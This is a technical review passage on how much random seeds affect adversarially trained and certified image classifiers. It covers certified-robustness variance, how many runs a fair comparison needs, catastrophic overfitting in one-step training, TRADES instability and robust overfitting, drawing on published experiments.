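Tiny differences between runs can matter because training amplifies them early on. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight early in training was enough to make two copies of a network diverge. Ordinary runs, which also differ in data order and augmentation, should diverge at least as much. Wider and shallower networks were more stable, as were networks whose learning rate rose gradually at the start, but no combination of settings removed the instability near initialisation.

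The five networks of Wu and colleagues scored within about half a point of one another. If adversarial training behaves like the ordinary training that Kwok and colleagues studied, those networks ended up with quite different weights, and their similar scores would come from the method and the data rather than a shared training path.

### Ten networks with equal accuracy and unequal certificates

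The spread is far larger in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. Minh Le and Phuong Cao trained ten small ResNets on MNIST, each from a different seed, and stopped each run at 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran the certification program α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

At ε = 0.007 the program certified 54.3% of the images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 points. Le and Cao reported a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points.

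They repeated the experiment on photographs of Mars's surface, which the networks classified as showing frost or not. These networks were about 84% accurate on the test set, and their certified robustness varied less. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the ten networks' scores on the first 50 images and their scores on the other 50.

| Dataset | ε | Mean share certified | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves |
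|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.73 |

Le and Cao stopped every MNIST run at the same test accuracy, 99.4%, which forced the accuracies together. The ratio they emphasise, with certified robustness varying 360 to 500 times as much as accuracy, therefore overstates the contrast. The networks may also differ in more than their seeds, because runs that reached that accuracy sooner trained for fewer steps, and Humayun and colleagues found that robustness can keep changing long after clean accuracy has settled.

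### Why the two results are compatible

Le and Cao trained their networks only on clean images. Ordinary training rewards correct answers but does not directly reward keeping the decision boundary far from each image. That distance can therefore vary more with the seed than under adversarial training, where the loss depends on it at every step.

The chosen budget magnifies the variation between seeds. Between ε = 0.006 and ε = 0.008, the mean certified share on MNIST falls from 81.6% to 22.3%, or about 30 points for every 0.001. If one network tolerates perturbations 0.001 larger than another on every image, their certified shares in this range will differ by about 30 points. So differences of about 0.001 between seeds are enough to produce the observed spread. That is about a quarter of one grey level out of 255, if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

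The small number of test images can't explain the spread. With 100 images and a mean of 54.3%, sampling error is about

√(0.543 × 0.457 / 100) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 points, and even this is too high, because all ten networks faced the same images.

We can compare the TRADES runs with the MNIST networks by converting the TRADES spread into tolerated perturbation as well. The TRADES networks (WideResNet-28-10) had a clean accuracy of 84.33% and a robust accuracy of 55.19% at 8/255. If accuracy falls linearly between the two, it drops about 3.6 points for each 1/255, so a standard deviation of 0.23 points corresponds to about 0.06/255, less than 1% of the budget. For the MNIST networks, the spread of 0.001 is 14% of the budget. The seed therefore seems to matter nearly 20 times as much without adversarial training, though the raw standard deviations, 28.9 and 0.23, would suggest a factor of about 125.

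Part of that 14% may come from the verifier. An image counts as certified only if the proof finishes in time, so an image that is safe but hard to verify counts the same as one with a known adversarial example. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes that hard verification problems often can't be solved with any reasonable computing budget, and that researchers developed certified training partly to produce networks that are easier to verify. If some seeds produce networks that are harder to verify, certified robustness will vary even where true robustness does not.

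Le and Cao chose a five-minute limit because α,β-CROWN needed no longer than that for the vast majority of the problems it solved in a verification competition. This suggests a somewhat longer limit would change little, but it doesn't show that the unsolved images were unsafe. Their results combine timeouts with genuine failures. Attacking the same ten networks with PGD would help separate the two, because any image on which PGD succeeds is a genuine failure.

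Certified robustness varies much less between seeds when networks are trained for it. One common method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the range of values each part of the network could take under any allowed perturbation and trains on the worst outcome these ranges permit. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of such methods, includes three IBP runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. On average, 55.32% of images were certified, almost the same as the 54.3% of Le and Cao, but the standard deviation was 0.68 points instead of 28.9. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a budget 14 times that of Le and Cao, the standard deviation was 0.03 points, but this is less informative because 98.25% of images were certified, which left little room for variation. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) also describes the variation as "relatively small" after three further runs of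 two related methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

These comparisons differ in network and dataset as well as in training method. A better-controlled experiment would train a small ResNet twice from each of ten seeds, once on clean images and once on adversarial examples, and test all twenty networks with the same attack and verifier.

### Are published gains just noise?

Le and Cao compared their standard deviations with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reports a confidence interval. The largest gain in each paper ranges from 2.04 to 9.85 points. The MNIST standard deviation is significantly larger than all of these gains (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹³). The largest standard deviation on the Mars images, 11.8, is significantly above the second-largest gain of 8.5 points (p = 0.046) but not above the largest, 9.85 (p = 0.17). The p-value of 0.046 is too low, because 11.8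 is the highest of six standard deviations and the other five lie between 4.9 and 6.3.

Le and Cao conclude that the published gains are probably unconvincing. They rightly criticize the lack of confidence intervals, but they judge the gains against the spread among networks trained on clean images, which is a poor comparison because the research mostly trains networks to be certifiably robust. If the standard deviation among networks trained that way is closer to the 0.68 points in *CTBENCH*, the difference between single runs of two equally good methods has a standard deviation of 0.68 × √2 ≈ 0.96 points. Even the smallest of the 11 gains is about twice that.

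Uneven tuning seems more likely than the seed to distort these comparisons. CTBENCH's IBP result on CIFAR-10 is about 2.5 points above the figure published earlier for the same method, a gap of more than three standard deviations. Kaulen and colleagues searched systematically for good settings of several certified-training methods and found that many published settings had been poorly tuned. They also found that recent progress was much smaller than the literature suggests, especially at larger budgets.

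### Lucky seeds and lucky test sets

If one seed gives a better score than another, the network may be more robust, or it may just suit the images in the test set. Splitting the test set in half helps to distinguish these cases, because a more robust network should score better on both halves.

In Le and Cao's MNIST experiments, seeds that did well on one half of the data also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97, so the networks do differ in how much of the data α,β-CROWN can certify. On the Mars images the correlation fell as low as 0.31, and Le and Cao warn that a seed that did well in their tests may not do well on new data.

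The weak correlations are roughly what such small test sets should give. If V is the variance of the networks' true scores and N is the variance that sampling error adds on one half of the images, the expected correlation is

r = V / (V + N).

On MNIST at ε = 0.007, V is about 810 and N about 50, so r ≈ 0.94. For the Mars images at ε = 0.0006, V is about 11 and N about 47, so r ≈ 0.19. At ε = 0.0009, where the networks differ more, r rises to 0.71, close to the observed 0.73. The calculation exaggerates the noise because it treats all images as equally difficult, and every correlation Le and Cao observed is indeed above the prediction. With only ten networks, the correlations are also very uncertain, and the 95% interval around 0.31 is about −0.4 to 0.8. The Mars result may therefore mean only that 50 images are too few to pick out the better networks.

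A seed that gives higher clean accuracy than others on one test set is hardly more likely to do so on another. Le and Cao cite *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023), in which K. Jordan compared the accuracy of repeated runs on two separate test sets and found a correlation of 0.03. Jordan concluded that the runs have nearly the same accuracy on the whole population of images the test set is drawn from. They differ on a particular test set because each run happens to get different borderline images right.

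The same could be true of robust accuracy after adversarial training. Let pᵢ be the probability, over random seeds, that a network withstands the attack on image i. If the outcomes on different images are independent, the variance of robust accuracy on n test images is

(1/n²) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

An image contributes most to the spread when pᵢ = 0.5 and nothing when every run gives the same result. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 0.2 points requires an average pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) of 0.04. This would happen, for example, if 16% of the images had pᵢ = 0.5 and the other 84% gave the same result in every run. All the networks would then be equally robust in general, and the whole spread would come from the choice of test images.

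Any two of those networks would still disagree on about 800 images, half of those decided by a coin flip. A small standard deviation therefore doesn't show that runs fail on the same inputs. Nor does it show that their true robust accuracies are equal, since differences in general robustness could produce the same 0.2 points. The split-half test could distinguish such differences from coin flips in adversarially trained networks, but it would need many more than five seeds.

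### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose a new method improves robust accuracy by 0.5 points and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.2. With one run of each method, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.28. The 0.5-point gap is 1.8 times that, so two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about 8% of the time.

Averaging over n runs of each method reduces the noise in the difference to σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain δ at the usual 5% significance level, the gain must be about 2.8 times this noise. Solving for n gives

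n = 2 · (2.8σ / δ)².

With σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, n is 2.5, so each method needs three runs, or four if the researchers have to estimate σ from the same runs.

| Standard deviation between seeds (points) | True gain (points) | Runs of each method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 23 |
| 0.68 (IBP on CIFAR-10) | 2.04 | 2 |
| 28.9 (clean training, MNIST) | 9.85 | 135 |

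The number of runs needed grows with the square of σ/δ, so it rises quickly for small gains and noisy methods. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) contains a similar estimate for a defence that classifies many noisy copies of each image and takes a vote. Nine runs in one setting had a standard deviation of 0.4 points in clean accuracy, so an average precise to 0.1 points would take 16 runs there and roughly 400 in the noisiest setting.

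*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* runs each method three times, which is enough to support some of its claims. On CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet-28-10, its new loss beats TRADES by 0.60 points under AutoAttack, more than four times the standard error of the difference. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the gain is 0.29 points, or 2.2 standard errors, which is too little to be convincing with three runs per method.

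The formula assumes that runs scatter around a single value. It fails when some runs end up robust and others collapse, because an average of three runs then depends mostly on how many collapsed.

Reporting an average over seeds also removes a bias that comes from tuning. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) gives certified accuracies of 74% and 86.8% for two IBP networks on MNIST. When its authors reran the training with ten seeds, these were the best results of the ten. They expected this because they had tuned the settings on the seed that produced the published figures. If results follow a bell curve, the best of ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

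The adversarial-training results may have the same bias on a smaller scale. For both methods, the clean accuracy in Wu and colleagues' main results matches that of the first of five runs, and that run had the highest robust accuracy of the five, about 0.2 points above the mean. Cho and colleagues' main result is the second best of their five runs. An extra 0.2 points matters little next to the 2.3-point gain that Wu and colleagues report, but it would be nearly half of a 0.5-point gain if only the new method benefited from it.

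## Why do some runs with identical settings end up robust and others not?

With some training methods, the seed determines whether the network ends up robust. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 four times with a one-step attack, changing only the seed. Two of the networks had about 50.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other two had about 7.5%.

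The two failures are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to many-step attacks suddenly collapses during one-step adversarial training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the collapse in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, while working on a faster form of adversarial training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained a ResNet-18 in 33 minutes with one-step FGSM and 117 minutes with many-step PGD.

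### How the collapse happens

FGSM assumes that the loss is nearly linear around each image:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

FGSM training lowers the loss only at the point the attack reaches, so a low loss there does not guarantee a low loss for every permitted perturbation. The network may be robust throughout the region, or the loss may rise partway along the attack's path and fall again before the end.

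Suppose that, along the FGSM direction, a hypothetical network A's loss rises steadily from 0.3 at the original image to 0.9 at 8/255. Network B's loss rises from 0.1 to 3 at about 4/255, then falls to 0.2 at 8/255. FGSM training favours B because it uses only the loss at 8/255. PGD moves in steps of 2/255, so it passes through the peak and fools B easily.

The collapse usually goes like this:

1. Early in training, the loss is close to linear around most images. FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations, and the network becomes more robust to both.
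2. The loss begins to bend, and the FGSM direction moves away from the PGD direction.
3. FGSM examples stop fooling the network. Training on them is now much like training on clean images, so nothing flattens the loss again.
4. Accuracy on FGSM examples jumps and clean accuracy often rises, while accuracy under PGD falls to about 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data).

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) reports this happening at around epoch 13 of FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Small steps in the FGSM direction caused more errors in the collapsed network than full-sized ones, as in network B. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in another collapsed network, which failed at an FGSM step of 2/255 but did well at 6/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, because the network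 resists only certain sizes of perturbation.

The final accuracies can look excellent when a model is tested only with FGSM. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 at a perturbation budget of 16/255. After the collapse, its accuracy was 80.8% on clean images and 76.6% on FGSM examples, but 0.00% under ten-step PGD.

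Pan followed the collapse more closely by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. In a rerun with more frequent checkpoints, the fall took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. There was some warning, because the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions (1 when they match, 0 when they are unrelated) had already dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the fall.

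Images that the network had classified with the smallest margin tended to become vulnerable first, and a separately trained network showed a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.48). So the data partly determine how the collapse spreads, even when the random seed determines whether it happens.

### Why training doesn't reverse it

Pan attributes the seed's influence to the training loss, which barely differs between a robust network and a collapsed one. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights, and in Pan's experiment the network with the averaged weights stayed robust while the one with the current weights collapsed. Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recalculating the attack along the way. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but the network lost about three quarters of its robust accuracy. Because the loss differs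 so little, training hardly pushes the weights back, and random variation between batches can carry them from one state to the other.

This argument is informal, and it doesn't cover every case. With plain FGSM training, all three of Pan's seeds collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Pan attributes this to a steady drift in one direction, which would make collapse nearly certain, with the seed affecting only when it happens. Chance had more influence on the four runs at the start of this section, which used a more stable method that penalizes differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. Even taking measurements during training changed which seeds collapsed, because the measurements used up random numbers that training would otherwise have drawn.

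### Runs that collapse and recover

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training on CIFAR-10 could work if each attack started from a random point within the budget. Accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 44.0%, and to 46.1% with a slightly larger step of 10/255, but it was 0% again with a step of 16/255. On MNIST, the details of the attack also affected how much results varied between seeds. An older method with a smaller random start and a smaller step averaged 34.6% robust accuracy over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 36.1 points, while their own version averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

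The random start did not make the method fully reliable. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Jana and colleagues, 2020) compared a successful run with a failed one, both trained for 30 epochs at the recommended settings. Tests once per epoch showed the failed run collapsing at around epoch 26 and no collapse in the successful run. Tests every ten batches showed that both runs had collapsed, but the successful one had recovered almost immediately.

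They suggest that the random start sometimes gives FGSM a useful direction even after the loss has become curved, so that the network trains on real adversarial examples again. To test whether robustness depends on this recovery, they removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robust accuracy on held-out images dropped. The network collapsed several times but recovered each time and ended up robust. An undefended network would need far more training to become robust, so a collapsed network must still be close to a robust one.

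Li, Jana and colleagues trained 25 networks with the random start on a 100-epoch schedule, each from a different seed, and all of them collapsed before epoch 70. The seed could determine whether a 30-epoch run succeeded, but on the longer schedule it affected only how soon the run failed.

### Causing the collapse on purpose

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tested whether the data can cause the collapse. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class:

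x̃ = x + s · v(y)

Here v(y) is the pattern for class y, with values of +1 or −1, and s is its strength. Each pattern identifies the label, so a network can classify the images without using their original content. The researchers then ran FGSM training with budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, which cause no collapse on the original images.

The result depended on how the pattern's strength compared with the budget. When the pattern was much weaker than the budget, the network did not use it and was about as robust as on the original data. When it was much stronger, the pattern alone was enough for robust classification. When the two were similar, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero. These results are averages over three seeds.

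In one of the cases where training collapsed, the pattern had a strength of 8/255 and the attacker had a budget of 6/255. An attacker with that budget can cancel most of the pattern, and the image's own content can sometimes cancel the rest, so a robust network has to combine the pattern with the original content. The researchers checked which of the two each network used by testing it on images without patterns and on images with the wrong class's pattern. A network trained with PGD used both, while one trained on clean images used only the pattern. The network trained with FGSM used both until it collapsed at about epoch 8, and after that it used only the pattern.

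The researchers also measured how sharply the loss curved around the images. The curvature at first rose under both PGD and FGSM training, which suggests that combining the two kinds of feature requires a less linear network. PGD training then limited the curvature, but under FGSM it grew to about 100 times the PGD level. As a control, the researchers removed from each image any content that overlapped with the patterns. The network then no longer had to combine features, the curvature stayed low, and none of the settings they tried led to a collapse.

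The experiment shows that changing the data is enough to cause the collapse. It is weaker evidence that features of the same kind cause it in ordinary photographs. Curvature does grow similarly with ordinary photographs, and filtering fine detail out of the original CIFAR-10 images prevented the collapse at 8/255, raising robust accuracy after FGSM training from 0% to 47.0%. The same filter didn't help at 16/255.

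*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. Zhao and colleagues found that FGSM perturbations generated against a collapsed network contain patterns specific to each class. They compared these patterns to the triggers in a backdoor attack, where someone trains a model to respond to a hidden signal. If the network can use these patterns to identify the class, that would explain why it sometimes classifies attacked images better than clean ones.

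### Noise, gradient alignment and step size

Most remedies try to make the one-step attack hard to evade, for example by adding more noise. Random-start FGSM normally clips the final perturbation to the budget, but Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli left out this step during training. Accuracy under PGD rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and the largest budget at which training stayed stable rose from 8/255 to 11/255. The related method N-FGSM also draws its starting noise from a range wider than the budget.

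Another approach is to keep the loss nearly linear. GradAlign adds a penalty of

1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ),

where η is random noise within the budget. The penalty is zero when the gradient points the same way at both places, which is what FGSM needs. But calculating it requires extra gradients, so the method loses most of its speed advantage.

Pan and Yao trained each method in their benchmark with three seeds. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with standard deviations after the ± signs.

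| Training method | Accuracy under PGD, 10 steps (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.99 ± 0.33 | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 49.15 ± 5.09 | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 53.64 ± 0.25 | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 53.57 ± 0.44 | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 94 |
| ELLE (penalty for a non-linear loss) | 50.74 ± 3.46 | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 49 |
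| PGD with weight averaging | 55.05 ± 0.34 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 117 |

Plain FGSM looks stable here because the benchmark keeps each run's best checkpoint, judged by accuracy under PGD on held-out images. If every run collapses at about the same time, as Pan's three did, every score comes from shortly before the collapse. The large standard deviation for ELLE suggests that its runs had different outcomes. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce that mean and standard deviation.

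A further option is to change the size of the attack's step. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe a method by Kim and colleagues that tries shorter steps along the FGSM direction and uses the shortest one that fools the network. This targets the peak in network B's loss, but trying several lengths takes extra computation. Teymourian and colleagues avoid most of that cost by comparing two gradients that one-step training almost produces anyway, one at the attack's starting point and one at the adversarial example. They set the largest permitted step to

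min( α_max, α₀ / (1 − v) ),

where α_max and α₀ are constants and v is a running measure of how well the two gradients agree. If v falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the second term shrinks to a fifth of its former size. The method then draws a random step for each pixel value, up to this limit. A related measure of agreement, PertAlign, began to fall about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated. In their experiments the method consistently prevented the collapse, with the same settings on every dataset and architecture.

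Other recent methods act on the weights. Zhao and colleagues penalise weights that lie far from their layer's average, which kept training stable. They also tried to repair collapsed networks by training them on clean images, but the collapse soon returned. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. All four runs with this rule ended up robust, averaging 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, and only one needed a reset. Pan points out that four successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%. The reset also didn't work for plain FGSM training, where the running average also drifts.

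The timing of the reset mattered a great deal. Pan repeated one run with the same seed but a threshold of 10 points instead of 8. The two runs were identical through epoch 18. The 8-point threshold triggered the reset at the first sign of collapse, and the network ended at 50.6%. The 10-point threshold triggered it an epoch later, when the average already included collapsed weights, and the network ended at 7.9%.

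### Starting from a robust network

The starting weights also seem to matter. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) started with a Swin transformer, a type of image network, already adversarially trained on another dataset. They trained it further with FGSM for 40 epochs on Caltech256, a set of photographs of everyday objects, updating all the weights in some experiments and only a small part of them in others.

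| What FGSM training updates | Budgets at which training stayed stable |
|---|---|
| All weights | up to 8/255 |
| Small added layers (Adapter) | up to 12/255 |
| Only the bias terms (BitFit) | up to 16/255 |
| Only the final layer | up to 32/255, the largest tested |

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli cite earlier experiments in which plain FGSM training from scratch on CIFAR-10 failed at budgets above 6/255. Zhao and Bagchi also trained a network from scratch at 8/255, and its robustness fell to nearly zero. At the same budget, FGSM training of all the pretrained network's weights left it only 0.3 points less robust than PGD training did. Adding a random start or GradAlign did not help, as we would expect if there was no collapse to prevent.

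The same one-step method can fail or succeed depending on the starting weights. But the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the network trained from scratch was a ResNet-50 and the pretrained one was a Swin transformer. Training the same Swin transformer from random weights on the same images would show how much of the difference comes from pretraining. The limits on what training may change could separately explain the results at the larger budgets. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that a network whose features are mostly fixed is less able to move into the collapsed state.

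### TRADES can fail too

Many-step attacks greatly reduce the risk of collapse but don't always remove it. TRADES, which penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images, uses a ten-step attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) used TRADES to train ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with the same settings but different seeds. Some runs produced networks with masked gradients, which made PGD ineffective without making the networks robust.

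| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% | 24.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% | 12.2% |

Square is the black-box attack in AutoAttack. It caused about as many errors as PGD on the regular network, but far more on the unstable one. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square.

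With β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, training was unstable for 7 of 10 random seeds. The test was repeated with other settings, and each cell in the table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten.

| β | Batch 128, rate 0.01 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 512, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
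| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 12 of these 15 settings, all ten seeds had the same outcome. The seed made a difference only in a narrow range between settings that nearly always worked and settings that nearly always failed. A small β, small batches and a high learning rate all make failure more likely.

The dataset matters too. With a batch size of 256 and β = 1, only one of six runs on CIFAR-10 was unstable, compared with all ten on CIFAR-100. This helps explain why three TRADES runs on CIFAR-10 in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* differed by only a few tenths of a point under AutoAttack.

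Most of these experiments kept the learning rate constant. When Li and colleagues lowered it after epochs 100 and 150, all three runs with β = 1 were still unstable, but none of the three with β = 3 were. If the failure rate at β = 3 had stayed at 70%, the chance of three stable runs would have been only about 3%, so the lower learning rate probably helped.

The cause resembles that of catastrophic overfitting. The TRADES attack is meant to increase the difference between two outputs, and training to reduce it, so training can succeed by making the attack fail. In some epochs of an unstable run, the network classified attacked training images better than clean ones. When Li and colleagues replaced the TRADES attack with ordinary PGD, which uses the correct label, the instability almost disappeared, but clean accuracy fell from 53.4% to 50.3%.

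### A warning signal and runs that recover unaided

Accuracy under PGD doesn't reveal this failure, so Li and colleagues used a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an adversarial example xᵏ that the attack reached after k steps from the original image x, it is

FOSC(xᵏ) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ⟨ x + δ − xᵏ, ∇ₓL(xᵏ) ⟩ = ε · ‖∇ₓL(xᵏ)‖₁ − ⟨ xᵏ − x, ∇ₓL(xᵏ) ⟩.

The angle brackets denote multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. FOSC uses the gradient at the point where the attack stopped to estimate how much more the loss could rise. A high value means the attack stopped too early or in the wrong place.

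Suppose an image has two pixel values, the budget is 8, and the gradient at the end of the attack is (0.03, −0.01). The best perturbation according to this gradient is (8, −8). If the attack ends there, FOSC is 8 × 0.04 − (0.24 + 0.08) = 0. If it ends at (8, 2), FOSC is 0.32 − (0.24 − 0.02) = 0.10, because the second value should have decreased.

In one unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102 while accuracy under PGD changed only slightly. FOSC can detect a rugged loss that traps the attack, but it's also zero when the gradient is zero, so it would miss a defence that removes the gradient, such as rounding the colour values.

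Some unstable runs recovered without intervention, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. In their example, FOSC fell to nearly zero at epoch 142 and clean accuracy on the training images dipped slightly. They think a difficult batch caused an unusually large update, which moved the weights out of the rugged region.

They then tried to trigger such a recovery. Whenever FOSC passed a threshold, they added random noise to the images in the first ten of the next epoch's roughly 195 batches. When they reran the same seeds that had produced unstable networks, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, almost the same as the 20.1% of regular runs.

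### Choosing the best seed can choose a broken network

Researchers often train several networks and keep the one with the highest accuracy under PGD, because AutoAttack takes much longer. With TRADES, this can favour the failed runs. Unstable networks averaged 27.6% accuracy under PGD (standard deviation 1.3 points), compared with 24.4% for regular ones (0.06 points), so this method will nearly always pick an unstable network if there is one.

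At the setting where 70% of seeds are unstable, a single run has a 30% chance of being sound. If a researcher trains three networks and keeps the one that does best under PGD, the result is sound only if all three are. The chance of that is 0.3³, or about 3%, and it falls further with each additional network.

The same problem arises within a single run, where researchers use PGD to decide which checkpoint to keep. This works reasonably well for plain FGSM training, because accuracy under PGD drops to zero when the collapse happens. Wong and colleagues stopped training at the first sudden drop and kept a network with 38.9% robust accuracy from a run that would have ended at 0%. But choosing a checkpoint this way can hide a method's instability. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one version of a new one-step method collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100,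 but its score came from a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

When a collapse masks the gradients more thoroughly, PGD may not expose it. In one of Pan's experiments, accuracy against an attack with only three small steps rose to 86% while ten-step PGD showed the network losing its robustness. Ten steps aren't always enough either. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that AutoAttack could break collapsed networks trained on larger images with added patterns, but PGD could not.

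A safer procedure is to run a black-box attack on every candidate before comparing scores, or to reject checkpoints with a high FOSC, as Li and colleagues do. Pan found that agreement between the FGSM and PGD directions could also identify a collapsed checkpoint, which had scored 43% under PGD on held-out images but 7.5% under AutoAttack. Another collapsed run passed both checks, scoring 59% under PGD on the held-out images, with its FGSM and PGD directions agreeing closely. Pan attributes this to memorisation, although the run had never trained on the held-out images. On the test images, its accuracy was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack.

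## Does it matter when adversarial examples enter training and when training stops?

Training for too long can reduce robustness even if the run never collapses. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network throughout training. Accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped for the first time. By the end of training it was down to 48.6%, although the adversarial loss on the training images had kept falling. The 8.2-point decline is about forty times the typical standard deviation between seeds.

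Rice and colleagues called the decline "robust overfitting". It is gradual, unlike the sudden collapse in one-step training, and it also affects many-step training. They found it on every dataset they tried, including ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Budget | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training | Decline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
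| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping a checkpoint from before robust accuracy declines. It cancels most of the advantage reported for newer methods. TRADES, for example, had beaten the method of Mądry and colleagues by almost ten points under a 20-step PGD attack. Under the same attack, Rice and colleagues got 57.7% robust accuracy from plain PGD training on a WideResNet-28-10 just by stopping early, about a point above the published TRADES result. TRADES overfits too, and its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when they trained it to the end. The published gap probably came largely from comparing an early checkpoint of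 TRADES with a late checkpoint of PGD training.

Picking the checkpoint with the best test score slightly overstates robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues therefore held out 1,000 training images to decide when to stop. A ResNet-18 checkpoint chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, against 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test score. Early stopping therefore works without the test set. Any comparison of methods or optimisers should apply the same stopping rule to all of them.

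### Why longer training hurts

The decline starts when the learning rate drops. Rice and colleagues still saw a decline with smoother schedules, but it was more gradual and began from a lower peak. Wider networks were more robust overall but had a similar gap between their best and final checkpoints.

One likely cause is a shortage of data. A robust network must give the right answer throughout a region around each training image. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, argue that with too few images, the network fits these regions so closely that its decision boundary no longer suits new images. They fine-tuned the same pretrained ResNet-18 with six schedules that halved the learning rate at different intervals. The longer the network trained at each learning rate, the more robust it became on the training images and the less robust on the test images.

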